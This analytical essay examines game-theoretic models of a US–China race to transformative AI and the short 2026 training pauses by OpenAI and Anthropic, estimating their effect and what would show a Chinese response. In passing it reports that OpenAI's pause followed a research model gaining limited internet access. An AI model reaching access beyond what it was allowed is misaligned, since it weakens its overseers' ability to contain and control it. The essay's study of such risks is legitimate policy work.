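The expression on the left is what a country gains on average by accelerating alone. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, the gain is 2. If c is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, a country prefers the baseline as long as it expects its rival to keep to it too. An American slowdown could then lead to a Chinese one, but only if China believed in it. Mutual acceleration would still be stable, because a country that slows down alone still suffers the full harm from its rival's acceleration.

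RAND's repeated version adds timelines. In each round there is a probability p that AGI doesn't arrive, and the countries collect smaller benefits in the meantime. If the countries fix their pace in advance, neither gains by accelerating alone when

((1 − p)/p)·((0.5 − x)·(A − B) − c) < C − F

C is the interim benefit when both countries keep to the baseline, and F is the interim benefit of accelerating alone. If the gain from accelerating exceeds the risk by 1, C must exceed F by 0.11 when p is 90% but by 1 when p is 50%, so short timelines make restraint harder. If the risk exceeds the gain, short timelines make restraint easier. News that TAI is close could therefore make China more or less likely to hold back, depending on how dangerous its leaders think TAI is.

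Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. In this model, countries are already racing and have to decide when to deploy AGI. If a rival will deploy anyway, a country faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whether it goes first or waits. Write V for the value of winning, S for the value of coming second and R for that expected loss:

(V − R) − (S − R) = V − S

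R cancels out, so a worse catastrophe doesn't make waiting more attractive. R cancels only if the rival's behaviour, and hence the risk, is the same whether or not the country waits, which Tan in effect assumes. Tan contrasts this with RAND's model, in which the countries choose before the race begins. If the leader's pause makes its rival pause too, R falls and no longer cancels.

### What each side can see

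In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing more about a rival's progress can make a disaster more likely, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows exactly how much caution it must give up. According to Abraham and colleagues, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) examines how changing what rivals know can promote cooperation.

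Knowing whether a rival has stopped is more clearly helpful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger of continuing at some point outweighs the profit, even for a firm whose rival has already stopped. If the firms can see each other's actions immediately, either can stop at that point, confident that the other will follow. If they are slow to detect a stop, both may race until disaster. When the firms have only moderate trust in each other, somewhat faster detection can backfire, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped.

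These results assume that the two competitors are equal and that stopping is permanent. An American pause would be easier to reverse, and China would be starting from behind, so it might reasonably want to catch up before it stopped. The model still suggests that China would be more likely to pause if it could verify an American pause than if it only read about it.

### The pauses of 2026

American companies have now chosen some very short delays. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic then delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training, on a large body of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to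 address security* (2026) reports that Amodei could extend the delay if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

A rival could draw different conclusions from the two pauses. An incident at OpenAI is some evidence that advanced models are hard to contain. Chinese developers would share that problem, so a Chinese company might slow down for that reason alone. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement, which says that no safety or security incident caused the pause, so it gives China less reason to worry about its own models.

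Lifland reports that stopping pretraining for six weeks, while the rest of research and development continues, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. It comes from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. Amodei, by contrast, calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

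The delay therefore does not affect most sources of progress. In the model described in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), computing power grows at a fixed rate of about 180% a year, so chips keep accumulating whatever happens to a particular training run. Researchers can also improve models after pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this as a weakness of a different proposal, which would limit only pretraining.

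The estimate may miss some of what Anthropic is doing. A reader of StanislavKrym's post noted that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which would slow it down for longer than six weeks.

Waiting before using each new model for research has a larger effect, because the wait applies to every improvement. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, and the 14-day wait by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using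 the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

All these estimates are for the American side. If China doesn't respond and the whole American frontier is delayed by the estimated amount, a three-day delay would lower the American chance of being first by about a fifth of a percentage point. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would lower it from 95% to between 73% and 82%.

A pause by one company would delay the country even less. The American date is the date when the first American company gets there, and Anthropic's competitors are close behind or ahead. Anthropic's delay would move the national date by the full amount only if Anthropic was going to be first and no other American company could take its place.

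### What would show a Chinese response

The 2026 pauses are too short for model releases to show how China responded. Even if Anthropic's decision had set back the whole American frontier by six weeks, the average lag would differ by only 1.4 months between a full Chinese response and none. Individual lags since 2023 have had a standard deviation of 3.4 months, so it would take at least (2 × 3.4 / 1.4)², or about 24 lags, to distinguish the two cases with reasonable confidence. The earlier table had seven, from more than three years. With a true delay of two or three days, the two cases could not be told apart this way.

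Chinese release dates could also slip for other reasons. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect on November 19, less than two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, and American companies have been trying to block distillation. A late model from Moonshot in early 2027 would fit any of these explanations.

Decisions made before a model comes out would be better evidence. If an American pause gave China less to fear, its government might accept limits on its own training runs, or developers might postpone runs for which they already had enough chips. If China wanted to take advantage of the pause, it might pool chips from several companies into one project or suddenly spend more on computing power. Either response would be more convincing if it came soon after the pause and officials or executives gave the pause as their reason.

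A slowdown caused by having less to copy should instead show up as differences between companies. MiniMax and Moonshot have used Claude heavily, while DeepSeek's recorded use was small. If a long pause at Anthropic slowed MiniMax and Moonshot much more than DeepSeek, and the chip rule affected all three about equally, the likely cause would be having less to copy. If all three slowed equally, a loss of computing power or an order from Beijing to slow down would be more likely.

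Diplomacy might provide the earliest sign of whether China would also delay. Amodei welcomes steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would let each government tell the other that a company had paused and why, but China would still need a way to check that training had stopped.
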